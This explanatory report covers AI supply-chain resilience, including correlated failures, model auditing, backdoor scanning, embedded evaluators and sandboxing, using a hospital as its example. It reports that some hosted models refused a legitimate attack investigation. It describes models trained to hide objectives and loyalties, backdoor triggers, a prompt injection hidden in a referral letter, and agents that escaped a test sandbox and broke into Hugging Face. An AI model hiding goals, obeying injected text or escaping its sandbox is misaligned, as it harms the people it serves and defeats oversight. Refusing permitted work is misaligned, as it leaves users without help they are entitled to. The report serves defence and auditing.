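Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen examined such hidden connections in *The AI resilience challenge*, published on 23 November 2026. In *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, Cueto (2026) describes the two ways the report says losses can spread. One is concentration, when organisations share a supplier, and the other is correlation, when systems with no common supplier fail in the same way.

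Failures caused by concentration are usually obvious because everyone loses service at the same moment, but correlated errors can go unnoticed for a long time. If the assistants at two hospitals both understate the pain of patients who speak through an interpreter, both systems will appear to be running normally. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) explains that the pattern may emerge only when complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits accumulate at separate organisations.

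The study rests on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and Zurich sells insurance against such losses. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study does not measure how often widespread AI failures happen or what they cost, so it is better evidence of what insurers worry about than of how large the danger is. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* reports that the European Central Bank reached a similar view of the financial sector in November, finding that the same AI technology can expose firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

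Zurich advises organisations to map dependencies beyond their direct suppliers. The hospital can extend the inventory in its exit plan by asking both assistant vendors who provides their speech recognition, login system and security software, and which suppliers those companies use. Any company on both lists could cause both assistants to fail together. Security software is easy to forget, but in 2024 a faulty update to one such product disabled about 8.5 million devices, regardless of what other programs they ran.

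If vendors can't or won't answer, the hospital can estimate the shared fraction from incident records by counting how often the backup was also down when the main service failed. If that happened in 4 of 40 failures, the estimate is 10 percent. A short record with no overlap proves little, because even if the true fraction were 14 percent, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no overlap in 20 failures. Incident records also don't cover mistakes that both models make while running normally, only outages.

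### Switching to another model when one fails

The simplest use of a second supplier is failover, in which software sends requests to a backup model when the main one stops responding. Failover works best when the failure is obvious and affects only one company. It helps less with a fault like Cloudflare's, which can cut off access to several companies at once.

How a backup should differ from the main service depends on the expected failure. To protect against outages, it needs a different cloud and internet route. To protect against a government order, it needs a supplier outside that government's reach. If the concern is a compromised model, the backup should have different training data and, if possible, a different teacher model.

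A model can also fail by refusing legitimate work. The consultancy EY describes an investigation at Hugging Face, the model repository, in which some hosted models reportedly struggled to help analyse an attack. Their safeguards could not reliably distinguish an authorised investigation from an attempt to attack someone. Hugging Face instead ran its own copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the company Z.ai. A hosted model from a second supplier might not have helped if it had similar safeguards.

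Automatic failover also gives an attacker some influence over which model handles a request. Someone who can overload the main service, or make it refuse, can push work onto the backup. If the backup is a cheaper model that is easier to deceive, the system is only as safe as that model. The hospital could reduce this risk by limiting what the backup can do, such as letting it draft notes but not book appointments or change prescriptions until a member of staff has approved the switch.

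Failover works only for failures that the software detects. If the main model starts leaving allergies out of its notes, somebody has to compare the notes with something else to notice the omission.

### Checking code with several models

Comparison is easiest for software, because a program can be held for review before anyone uses it. The hospital's vendor could have one model write a change and two others inspect it, then block the change if either finds a flaw.

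Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of flaws. If their misses were independent, only 1 percent of flaws would get past both. If 30 percent of the misses had a common cause, the formula would give 0.3 × 10% + (0.7 × 10%)², or about 3.5 percent. A second reviewer would still be worth having, since it would catch nearly two thirds of the flaws the first missed. A third reviewer of the same kind would lower the figure only to about 3 percent.

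More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If any single objection blocks a change, and each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 percent of good changes, two independent reviewers would hold up almost 10 percent. The vendor could instead block a change only when a majority objects, which reduces false alarms but lets a flaw through when most of the models have the same blind spot. For changes that affect passwords or patient records, blocking on any objection is probably worth the delay.

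Different models seem to make similar mistakes when they write code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine of the leading models of their time. It found vulnerabilities in at least 62 percent of the programs, and the models differed only slightly and made broadly the same kinds of error. Today's models write better code, so the rate is out of date, but the similarity between models matters more here.

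A check that uses a different method can add more than another language model. A static analyser uses fixed rules to search code for known dangerous patterns, and a fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A formal proof can show that a program has a particular property for every possible input. Ghanem argues that these methods can restore independence for the types of fault they cover. An analyser that looks for memory errors won't detect that a program sends records to the wrong clinic, so the vendor still needs other checks.

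Reviewers also lose their independence when they see each other's conclusions. A person who reads a model's verdict before examining the code may accept it, and a model given another reviewer's report can copy its errors. The vendor should therefore collect the reviews separately and compare them afterwards.

### One supplier to build and another to review

If only one reviewer is affordable, it makes sense to use a different company's model from the one that wrote the code. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer is weak in the same places as the builder. Ghanem expresses this in a formula that goes back to the older research on separately written programs:

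chance that a flaw gets through = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the tasks on which the builder makes mistakes are also the ones on which the reviewer overlooks them.

In a made-up example, a builder writes 1,000 pieces of code, 100 of them hard. It leaves a flaw in half of the hard pieces and 5 percent of the easy ones, for a total of 95 flaws. The reviewer misses half of the flaws in hard code and 10 percent of those in easy code, so about 30 get through. The reviewer's average miss rate over all 1,000 pieces is 14 percent. Someone who applied that rate to the 95 flaws would expect only about 13 to get through.

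The ratio of the two figures, here about 2.2, measures the lack of independence. A vendor can estimate it without knowing which tasks are hard by asking people who had no part in the work to plant known flaws throughout a sample of code, then comparing how often the reviewer misses those flaws with how often it misses the builder's own. A ratio of 1 means the builder's and reviewer's errors are independent. The ratio can fall below 1 if the reviewer is strongest where the builder is weakest.

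Ghanem contrasts this with IEEE 1012, a leading engineering standard, which requires an independent checker to be separate from the developer in its technical work, management and finances. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. Ghanem wants customers to measure the independence of each pair of builder and reviewer instead of inferring it from an organisation chart. He also offers a broader hypothesis, that AI systems which build, defend and test software will fail together, but says it still needs direct measurement.

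Separate suppliers probably help more against sabotage than against ordinary mistakes. Two models may overlook the same difficult error because they learned from the same code. But if an insider at one company trains its model to plant a particular flaw, the other company's model hasn't been trained to ignore it. The insider could choose a flaw that popular reviewing models tend to miss, so the vendor should not always use the same reviewing model or reveal which one it uses. An attacker who poisoned public web pages might also have affected both models, if both were trained on those pages.

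No combination of models can correct a wrong instruction. If the written requirements for the hospital's assistant omit drug allergies, one model can build exactly what they describe and another can correctly confirm that the system meets them. Ghanem therefore keeps people in charge of the requirements, responsible for the result, and able to stop the system.

Automated checking is fairly cheap. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws without human help, along with 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. The average cost was about $152 per task. A second check at that price is easy to justify for code that many hospitals depend on, though acting on its findings will cost more than the check itself.

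### What a second supplier costs

Each added supplier has its own access keys, software packages, account settings and update schedule, and an attacker may find a weakness in any of them. Testing also increases, because a vendor whose product connects to five hospital systems has five combinations to test with one model and ten with two. A small team that divides its attention between two suppliers may secure both badly.

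Data exposure is a more serious drawback. When two companies receive every patient conversation, a thief needs to break into only one. The thousand-firm comparison shows how much this can offset the benefit. The table again uses the average of the squared number of victims. It assumes that each supplier has a 1 percent yearly chance of an outage and the same chance of a data theft, that 10 percent of these events have a common cause, and that each event affects all of a supplier's customers.

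| How 1,000 firms use suppliers | Harm from lost service | Harm from stolen data |
|---|---|---|
| All use the same one | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Half use one and half use another | 5,540 | 5,540 |
| All use both and send all their data to both | 1,080 | 18,900 |

If each firm uses both suppliers, the harm from lost service falls to about a ninth, but the harm from theft nearly doubles. Dividing the firms between the two suppliers improves availability less but avoids the extra exposure to theft. This division protects the sector more than it protects any one member, because a hospital whose only supplier fails still loses its service, though a neighbouring hospital may be able to take its emergency patients.

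The hospital can avoid most of the added exposure by keeping its backup idle, testing it regularly with invented patients and sending it real consultations only while the main service is down. This works for failover but not for continuous cross-checking, in which both models need the same material. For cross-checking, the hospital could send the second model only the part it needs, such as a medication list without the patient's name.

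A gateway that connects the suppliers can become a common cause of failure. The attacks on LiteLLM showed that a gateway can expose the keys to every supplier. A gateway can also break down. If every request passes through it and it is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, it adds almost as much downtime as the two model services failing together, raising the total in the first example from 0.11 to about 0.21 percent.

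A vendor can limit this by keeping a direct connection to its backup supplier, with a key that the gateway never holds. Staff would have to maintain a route they rarely use, and without regular tests it may not work when the gateway fails.

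## Auditing the platform, its software and its models

A hospital with two suppliers still has to decide whether to trust what each one delivers. Audits can help, but different audits check different things. A file from the right company can still contain malicious code, and honestly built software can still run a model with a hidden loyalty. Auditors have precise, inexpensive ways to check where software came from, but their methods for finding out what a model might do are much newer and less reliable.

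### Who published this file

To sign a file, its publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The publisher then signs the hash with a private key. If the hospital's vendor downloads a tampered copy of an open-weight model from a mirror site, the signature will not match.

A model usually has many files, and an attacker could change its behaviour by editing a settings file without touching the weights. The publisher therefore lists the hash of every file and signs the list. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a common method for signing models. A signature covers only the publisher's own files, so anyone who adapts the model has to sign their version, and users have to decide whether they trust that person too.

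Signing and publishing both depend on keys, which attackers can steal. PyPI recommends trusted publishing, in which the build service proves its identity to the package index and receives a token that soon expires. A thief would have to use this token at once, whereas an older kind may work for years. Trusted publishing also leaves a signed record that lets users notice when a release has bypassed the project's normal process. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the attack in March 2026, but it could not prevent the October attack, in which the malicious release came from LiteLLM's own release system.

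Users can protect themselves with a lock file, which records the hash of every package they chose. A list of names and version numbers is weaker because it does not record what the packages contained.

### Was it built from the stated source

The attack on SolarWinds, discovered in December 2020, showed that a malicious program can carry a valid signature. SolarWinds makes Orion, which companies and governments use to manage their networks. Intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence broke into the company's build system. When a build of Orion began, their software replaced one source file with an altered copy. It restored the original afterwards, so programmers who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong.

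SolarWinds then signed the update as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the intruders then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The signature correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds, but not what had happened during the build.

A provenance record adds some of that information by listing which version of the source code went into a build, which system ran the build and what instructions it followed. This exposes a package that someone built from different code on a private laptop. It would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the build system would have recorded the official source while compiling the doctored file.

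Reproducible builds avoid relying on one build system. A second organisation compiles the same source on its own machines and checks that its result is bit-for-bit identical. The developers first have to remove harmless differences between builds, such as recorded build times. A swapped source file would then cause a mismatch unless the attacker had also corrupted the second build. As with backup suppliers, the two builders should share as little as possible.

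### Checking the compiler

Two separate builders may still use the same compiler, and Thompson showed that a compiler can hide malicious code that appears nowhere in the source. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a test for this, based on an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998.

Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its published source code and *T* a compiler from another maker. Write c(*s*, *X*) for the program that results from compiling *s* with *X*. The test has three steps:

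1. Compile *s* with *A*. The result, c(*s*, *A*), should be identical to *A*. This is only a control, because a malicious compiler can reproduce itself too.
2. Compile *s* with *T*. The result, c(*s*, *T*), will usually look different from *A*, because *T* translates code in its own way. But it should behave as *A* is supposed to behave, since it comes from the same source.
3. Use c(*s*, *T*) to compile *s* again. The result, c(*s*, c(*s*, *T*)), should be identical to *A*.

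The last comparison works because the tester does not run *A* in steps 2 and 3. If *A* contains a hidden change, it cannot copy that change into the final program, so the two files will differ.

The second compiler, *T*, can contain malicious code, as long as that code would not affect this compilation in the same way as the hidden code in *A*. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. Wheeler suggests making this harder by choosing a *T* with a separate history, preferably one older than *A*, and running it on a different type of computer. *T* can be very slow, since it has to compile only one program.

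A match shows that the source code accurately describes the compiler, but someone still has to check the source for openly malicious instructions. An attacker could also put such instructions into one release and remove them from the source of the next, leaving the compiled program infected. Repeating the test for every release is therefore safest. Most users would not want to do this themselves, but a trusted organisation could do it for them and publish the hashes. The maker would not have to publish its source code.

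In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) added a formal proof and applied the test to four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted compiler from another researcher's published work.

### Has everyone received the same version

An operator might send a doctored update to one hospital, voluntarily or under a government order, while everyone else gets the normal one. Both updates would have valid signatures. A public transparency log makes the doctored update harder to hide. The publisher adds the hash of every release to a list that anyone can read, and users' software refuses any release that is not on it.

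The log hashes the hashes together in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single value remains. Changing any old entry would change that final value. The log's operator proves that a release is in the log by supplying one additional hash for each round of pairing. For a log with *n* entries, the proof needs about log₂ *n* of these hashes, so 20 are enough for a million releases.

A dishonest log operator could show the hospital one list and the public another. To catch this, independent witnesses compare the final values that different users received. Web browsers rely on similar logs to expose fraudulent website certificates, and the Go programming language uses one for its packages.

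With a log, LiteLLM's maintainers could have received an alert about the malicious version, which none of them had approved, and an investigator could later establish exactly who was exposed. But a log does not show that a release is safe, since the malicious version could have been logged and been identical for every user.

Hosted models are harder to audit because customers receive the model's answers instead of its files. An operator could log a hash of the model's weights and standing instructions, but a hospital that uses the model to write notes could not tell from a note which version had written it.

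### Why nobody can rebuild a model to check it

An auditor cannot look up a model's rule for mentioning allergies, because each behaviour depends on many weights and each weight affects many behaviours.

Repeating the training to compare results is rarely practical either. An outsider would need all the data, the software and the random numbers, which companies keep secret. Even then, the result would probably differ slightly, because AI chips add numbers in varying orders and round as they go. For example, if a computer keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 1,001. Such differences accumulate over a long training run, so two runs can produce different weights even if nobody tampered with either.

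The cost is also high. Suppose a model needed 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. Retraining would take

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

or about $14 million at $2 an hour, and the largest models need far more.

An auditor could instead repeat short parts of the training, starting from copies of the model saved along the way and allowing for small rounding differences. If the company saved 1,000 copies and the auditor repeated 20 randomly chosen parts, this would take only 2 percent of the computing needed to repeat all the training. But if someone had tampered with five of the parts, the auditor would have only about a 10 percent chance of repeating one of them. Someone would also still have to inspect the training data, because if the stated data contained poisoned documents, the repeated training would include them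 too.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Auditors can study a model in three main ways. With black-box access, they send it questions and read the answers. With white-box access, they can also examine its weights and internal activity. With access to the training data, they can see what the model learned from.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested how much an auditor's level of access matters. They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. The three teams with the weights and training data found the objective, but the one team that could only send it questions did not.

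This is good evidence that access can matter, but one team's failure isn't enough to show how much. The training data also included documents describing the grader's supposed flaws, which made searching it unusually revealing, and an attacker would try to leave fewer clues.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a narrow hidden loyalty in a model. Black-box audits rarely found it, but inspecting the training data worked better.

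*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison with less clear-cut results. The researchers trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

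| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that supplies the openings of many answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool meant to push the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. The white-box tools helped somewhat with the easier models but little or not at all with the harder ones. One reason is that a tool could produce useful evidence that the agent didn't use well. The agent sometimes ignored the tool, mistook noise for a clue, or failed to turn a clue into the right guess, so a more capable investigator might get more from the same tools.

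The best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but brought only modest gains when the model had learned from examples. Stronger training against confession largely removed those gains. Someone planting a loyalty would presumably choose the method that is harder to detect, so the overall success rates probably overstate how well the tools would work against a real attack. The best tools do not need access to the weights, but many hosted services do not let ordinary customers use a model in the ways these tools require.

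Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the most useful kind of access depends on the question. When their auditing program estimated whether a simple model favours one group of people over another, extra answers and computing power improved the estimate more than seeing inside the model did.

Access to the model's layers helped the auditor's program more than extra answers did when a dishonest developer substituted the model's response to a different question. The program's score was the chance that it would rank a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. With only the model's final decisions, it scored about 0.5 however many answers it had. With access to every layer, it averaged about 0.69. The models were very small, but the problem is realistic because an operator could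 treat an auditor's questions differently from a customer's.

A third test, on four open-weight language models, measured how well programs could recognise lies. A program given 3,000 conversations but no access to the model's internal activity scored 0.90. With only 100 conversations and access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 conversations and access to that layer, it scored 0.98. But programs that scored 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies averaged only 0.67 on new kinds. Auditors face the same difficulty when they look for a loyalty they have never seen.

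### Scanning for backdoors

Some auditors try to find a secret trigger directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that normally corrects a user who suggests the wrong capital of Peru, but agrees with the user after a particular phrase. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88 percent, so normal tests would not detect the trigger. The paper reports that the phrase can still be recovered from the fine-tuned weights.

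*TokenScanner* (2026) describes a scanner that checks small add-ons to image generators for hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. It tries every word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Fragments similar to the trigger often set off the behaviour too, so the scanner has more than one chance to find it. It raised no false alarms on 120 clean add-ons in each test setting. This is encouraging, but a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent would still raise none in a test of 120 about one time in 20. A 2.5 percent rate would also mean about 2,500 false alarms to investigate in a repository of 100,000 clean add-ons.

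Another scanner, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, lets a suspect model write freely in the hope that it will repeat poisoned text it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts was related to the backdoor. A score based on comparing two models made that text stand out, but it pointed only to the trigger's general subject.

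Backdoors from a model's original training may be harder to find than those added by fine-tuning. Researchers have studied Gaperon, a model whose makers openly planted a harmless Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), simple detectors still classified the text as English well into the model's later layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that such a backdoor may use the same internal components as ordinary language, so a scanner looking for unusual activity could miss it.

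A scan can reveal a backdoor's trigger, but if it finds nothing, it can rule out only the kinds of backdoor it was designed to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical scan could find the backdoor in some specially constructed models.

### What operators let auditors see

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only this version misses problems that arise during development or while the company uses the model internally. Such testing also doesn't examine the company's own procedures, for example whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

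Outside investigators had limited access after a 2026 incident in which some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers worked on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

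In September, the heads of several leading companies promised to let evaluators work inside their organisations with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR sent six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

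In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls. They have access only within an agreed scope, but may explain its limits publicly, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

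NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found these terms much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that the company invited them voluntarily.

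Apollo's and Transluce's projects mainly concern aims that a model develops by accident. A hospital worried that the operator had planted a loyalty in the model would need auditors with a different assignment, including permission to investigate the operator's management.

### What the law requires

Most of this access is voluntary. California's SB 53 requires leading developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the definition is so narrow that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits. The US government's testing framework is also voluntary, and the administration has declined to release key documents about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

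Some laws require audits for narrower purposes. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate powerful general-purpose models and demand access to them, including their source code, but it doesn't give a customer such as a hospital the right to send in its own auditor. Banks do get audit rights, because DORA requires them in contracts for critical services.

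### Trade secrets and leaks

Operators have legitimate reasons to limit access. A thief with a copy of the weights could remove the model's safeguards or run it without paying. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary queries can help someone copy a model or extract its training data. Anthropic adds that some safety information would be useful to attackers.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies also feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors, and discussed having employees watch them and barring anyone from evaluating two companies at once. A company's most valuable secrets may also be the facts an auditor needs to judge a risk, so a company with the right to remove secrets from a report could use it to remove unfavorable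 findings.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, under strict confidentiality and on the company's premises, so that the model's weights would never have to leave the building. An AI system could summarise anything too sensitive even for those auditors. The public would get a shortened report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would see the full version.

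Auditors who work on the operator's machines have to trust what those machines show them. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the upper two levels infeasible with current technology and organisation. They recommend the lowest level, which is roughly the best current practice, for leading AI systems generally, and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

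Independence is also a problem because the companies choose their evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the companies they assess. The consultancy Accenture may find the second condition hard to meet. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture is one of Anthropic's evaluators and also helps businesses deploy AI, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

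Evaluators could also agree to delay publication while a company repairs a flaw. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for repairs. A fixed deadline would prevent the company from using the delay to block publication indefinitely.

### After the next update

An auditor examines one version of a model, with the instructions and software around it, and the operator can change any of these the next day. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. If an audit takes six weeks and the operator makes a significant change every week, the report will be about six changes out of date when it appears.

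They recommend that every audit state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors could examine things that change slowly, such as the company's management, at regular intervals. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and software would continuously monitor for smaller changes.

The hospital could ask its vendor for the exact version that auditors examined, a list of later changes, and a promise not to switch versions without notice. Postponing an update keeps the audit relevant for longer but may also delay a security fix. Unless the operator can prove which software is running on its machines, the hospital has to take the operator's word that the audited version is writing its notes.

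## Isolating systems and slowing updates

Audits miss some faults, so customers also need barriers that limit how far a fault can reach. These barriers can go in four places: between a platform's customers, between an AI agent and the systems it works on, between the customer's data and the operator, and between a new release and the people who will run it.

### Between one customer and another

The surest way to separate customers is to give each its own machines, but AI chips are too expensive to leave idle between one customer's requests, so most providers put several customers on the same machine. They can separate these customers with virtual machines or containers. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software, so each customer gets a separate operating system. A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares the machine's operating system with other containers.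 Containers are cheaper and use less computing power and memory, but a flaw in the shared operating system or a careless setting can let a program in one container reach the others.

AI hosting services face an extra difficulty because their customers upload models, and some model files can run code. In 2024, researchers at Wiz uploaded such a file to Hugging Face, which both distributes and runs models. Hugging Face scanned uploads and marked the dangerous ones, but it ran them anyway because many users still relied on the older file format that allows this. The researchers' code escaped its container and found credentials that could have given access to other customers' private models.

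They found a second weakness in the service where customers host small applications. Hugging Face had isolated the finished applications fairly well, but not the system that built them. An attacker with access to the build system could have replaced other customers' applications with altered copies.

Wiz recommended stopping containers from using the identity of the machine they run on, requiring a login even for internal storage, limiting each customer's access to its own files, and running untrusted models in a closed environment. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on the repairs.

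Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a similar flaw at Replicate, another hosting service, and argues that the whole industry has trouble keeping tenants apart. Replicate learned of the flaw in January 2024 and fixed it, and a news report on Vulners found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Wiz also broke into a service run by SAP, which also fixed the problems. Ami Luttwak, a founder of Wiz, told TechTarget that containers are too easy to misconfigure and bypass to separate tenants securely. Wiz sells cloud security, but its three break-ins are good evidence for his view.

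Competing cloud providers can also share a flaw if they use the same software, such as Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets containers use Nvidia's chips. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) lists the toolkit among the products in which Wiz has found vulnerabilities. The first serious one, disclosed in September 2024, allowed a malicious container to take over its host machine. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, and it released a second in February 2025. That July, Wiz reported another flaw with a similar effect, which Nvidia also fixed. A provider that put each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine would have been much safer, because an attacker would have taken over only a machine that already belonged to their own account.

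Separate machines need separate keys. If one master key decrypts every customer's files, a thief who has it doesn't need to get from one machine to the next. Suppose an operator divides 1,000 customers into ten groups of 100, each with its own machines and keys. With a 1 percent yearly risk of a break-in, groups of 100 are small enough to match the separate systems in the thousand-firm comparison. But engineers usually manage all the groups from one control system. If one break-in in ten goes through that system and reaches everybody, the average of the squared number of victims is

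0.01 × (0.9 × 100² + 0.1 × 1,000²) = 1,090

compared with 100 if every break-in stays inside one group. More than nine tenths of that harm comes from the control system, so the operator should spend its next security budget there.

### Between an agent and the systems it works on

An agent can do harm even if the software around it has no flaws, because someone may deceive its model. For example, a referral letter might contain a sentence telling the AI to send the patient list to an outside address. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but the training sometimes fails, so they also restrict what the agent can do if it obeys.

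A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can reach only the files and machines it needs. It fails if an AI agent breaks out, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 before they attacked Hugging Face. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit vulnerable software, and they escaped by breaking into the systems that ran the test. The immediate damage was limited. A documentation assistant is far less likely to try to escape than a model instructed to attack software, but its sandbox is still a program that needs repairs and monitoring.

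Narrow permissions confine an agent to its job. For example, the hospital's assistant could read medication lists and save draft notes, but not delete records or sign prescriptions. Short-lived credentials stop working after minutes or hours. Limits on outgoing connections let the agent's machine contact only listed addresses. Such a list would normally have stopped the malicious code in LiteLLM from sending the keys it collected to the attackers' server.

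A worked example shows how much each of these measures helps. The hospital has 300,000 patient records, and the assistant handles 600 consultations a day. Malicious code copies the assistant's key, and the staff take 20 days to notice. No patient has more than one consultation in that time.

| What the key opens | Records exposed if the thief copies one key and leaves | Records exposed if the malicious code stays for 20 days |
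|---|---|---|
| All records, with no expiry | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Each day's patients, with no expiry | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Each day's patients, for one hour | 600 | 12,000 |
| One patient, for one hour | 1 | 12,000 |

Narrowing the key to each day's patients cuts the exposure by a factor of 25 in both columns. Expiry helps a great deal when the thief has only a copy of the key, but it does not help while malicious code on the machine collects each new key as it arrives. In that case, the limit on outgoing connections is the most useful control, because the code can read 12,000 records but cannot send them anywhere.

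An intruder who controlled the system that issues these short-lived keys could issue keys for any record. The stolen Microsoft signing key exposed the same weakness. The hospital can at least watch one issuing system more closely than hundreds of scattered keys, and set it to raise an alarm when it issues more keys than there are appointments.

Limits on what an agent can send are also imperfect, because most agents need to send something. If the assistant may email patients, an attacker could trick it into including another person's records. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that an agent is most dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. The hospital could split the work so that one agent reads referral letters and another sends appointment reminders. The first should pass on only a date and a time,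 since free text could carry a stranger's instructions to the second.

These controls slow work down, because an agent without permission to book an appointment has to ask a person. People who approve a hundred requests a day also stop reading them. If a hospital requires approval only for a few serious actions, such as changing a prescription, staff will probably review those requests more carefully.

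### Between the customer and the operator

None of the measures so far protects the customer from the operator, whose administrators can normally read the text the model works on.

Confidential computing limits administrators' access to customer data. The processor encrypts a program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who looks at the memory sees only scrambled data. The customer still needs to know which program is running in the protected memory, and remote attestation provides cryptographic evidence of this.

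Apple's Private Cloud Compute applies the same idea of attestation, originally on servers with Apple's own chips. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 announcement, promises that the servers use personal data only to answer the request, that Apple's staff cannot see it even during processing, and that no copy remains afterwards. A request goes through these steps:

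1. Apple publishes the software for its servers and enters the software's hash in a public transparency log.
2. When a server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A secret key built into the hardware signs this hash together with the server's public encryption key.
3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the hash in the public log. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
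4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's address and makes it hard to steer one person's requests to a server that an intruder controls.
5. The server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it.

In a description copied at ComputerBase, Apple calls the third step an enforceable guarantee. AI Engineer (2025), summarizing a conference talk on the design, explains that this means removing a forbidden capability instead of merely prohibiting its use. Apple left out the remote login and debugging tools that administrators normally use to look inside a running server, according to a passage of the announcement that Gruber (2024) quotes. An employee with a grudge, or an intruder with an employee's password, would not have these tools to misuse, but Apple's own engineers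 have a harder time diagnosing faults without them.

Attestation identifies the software but does not prove that it is harmless. Outside researchers can inspect what Apple publishes but may overlook a flaw. Apple also makes the phone that performs the check, so a government seeking access could try to force Apple to change the phone's software. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) praised the design but noted that the promise to retain nothing can hold only as long as the servers do nothing but answer requests, because training models on users' data would leave some of it in the weights. The operator can also still switch the service off.

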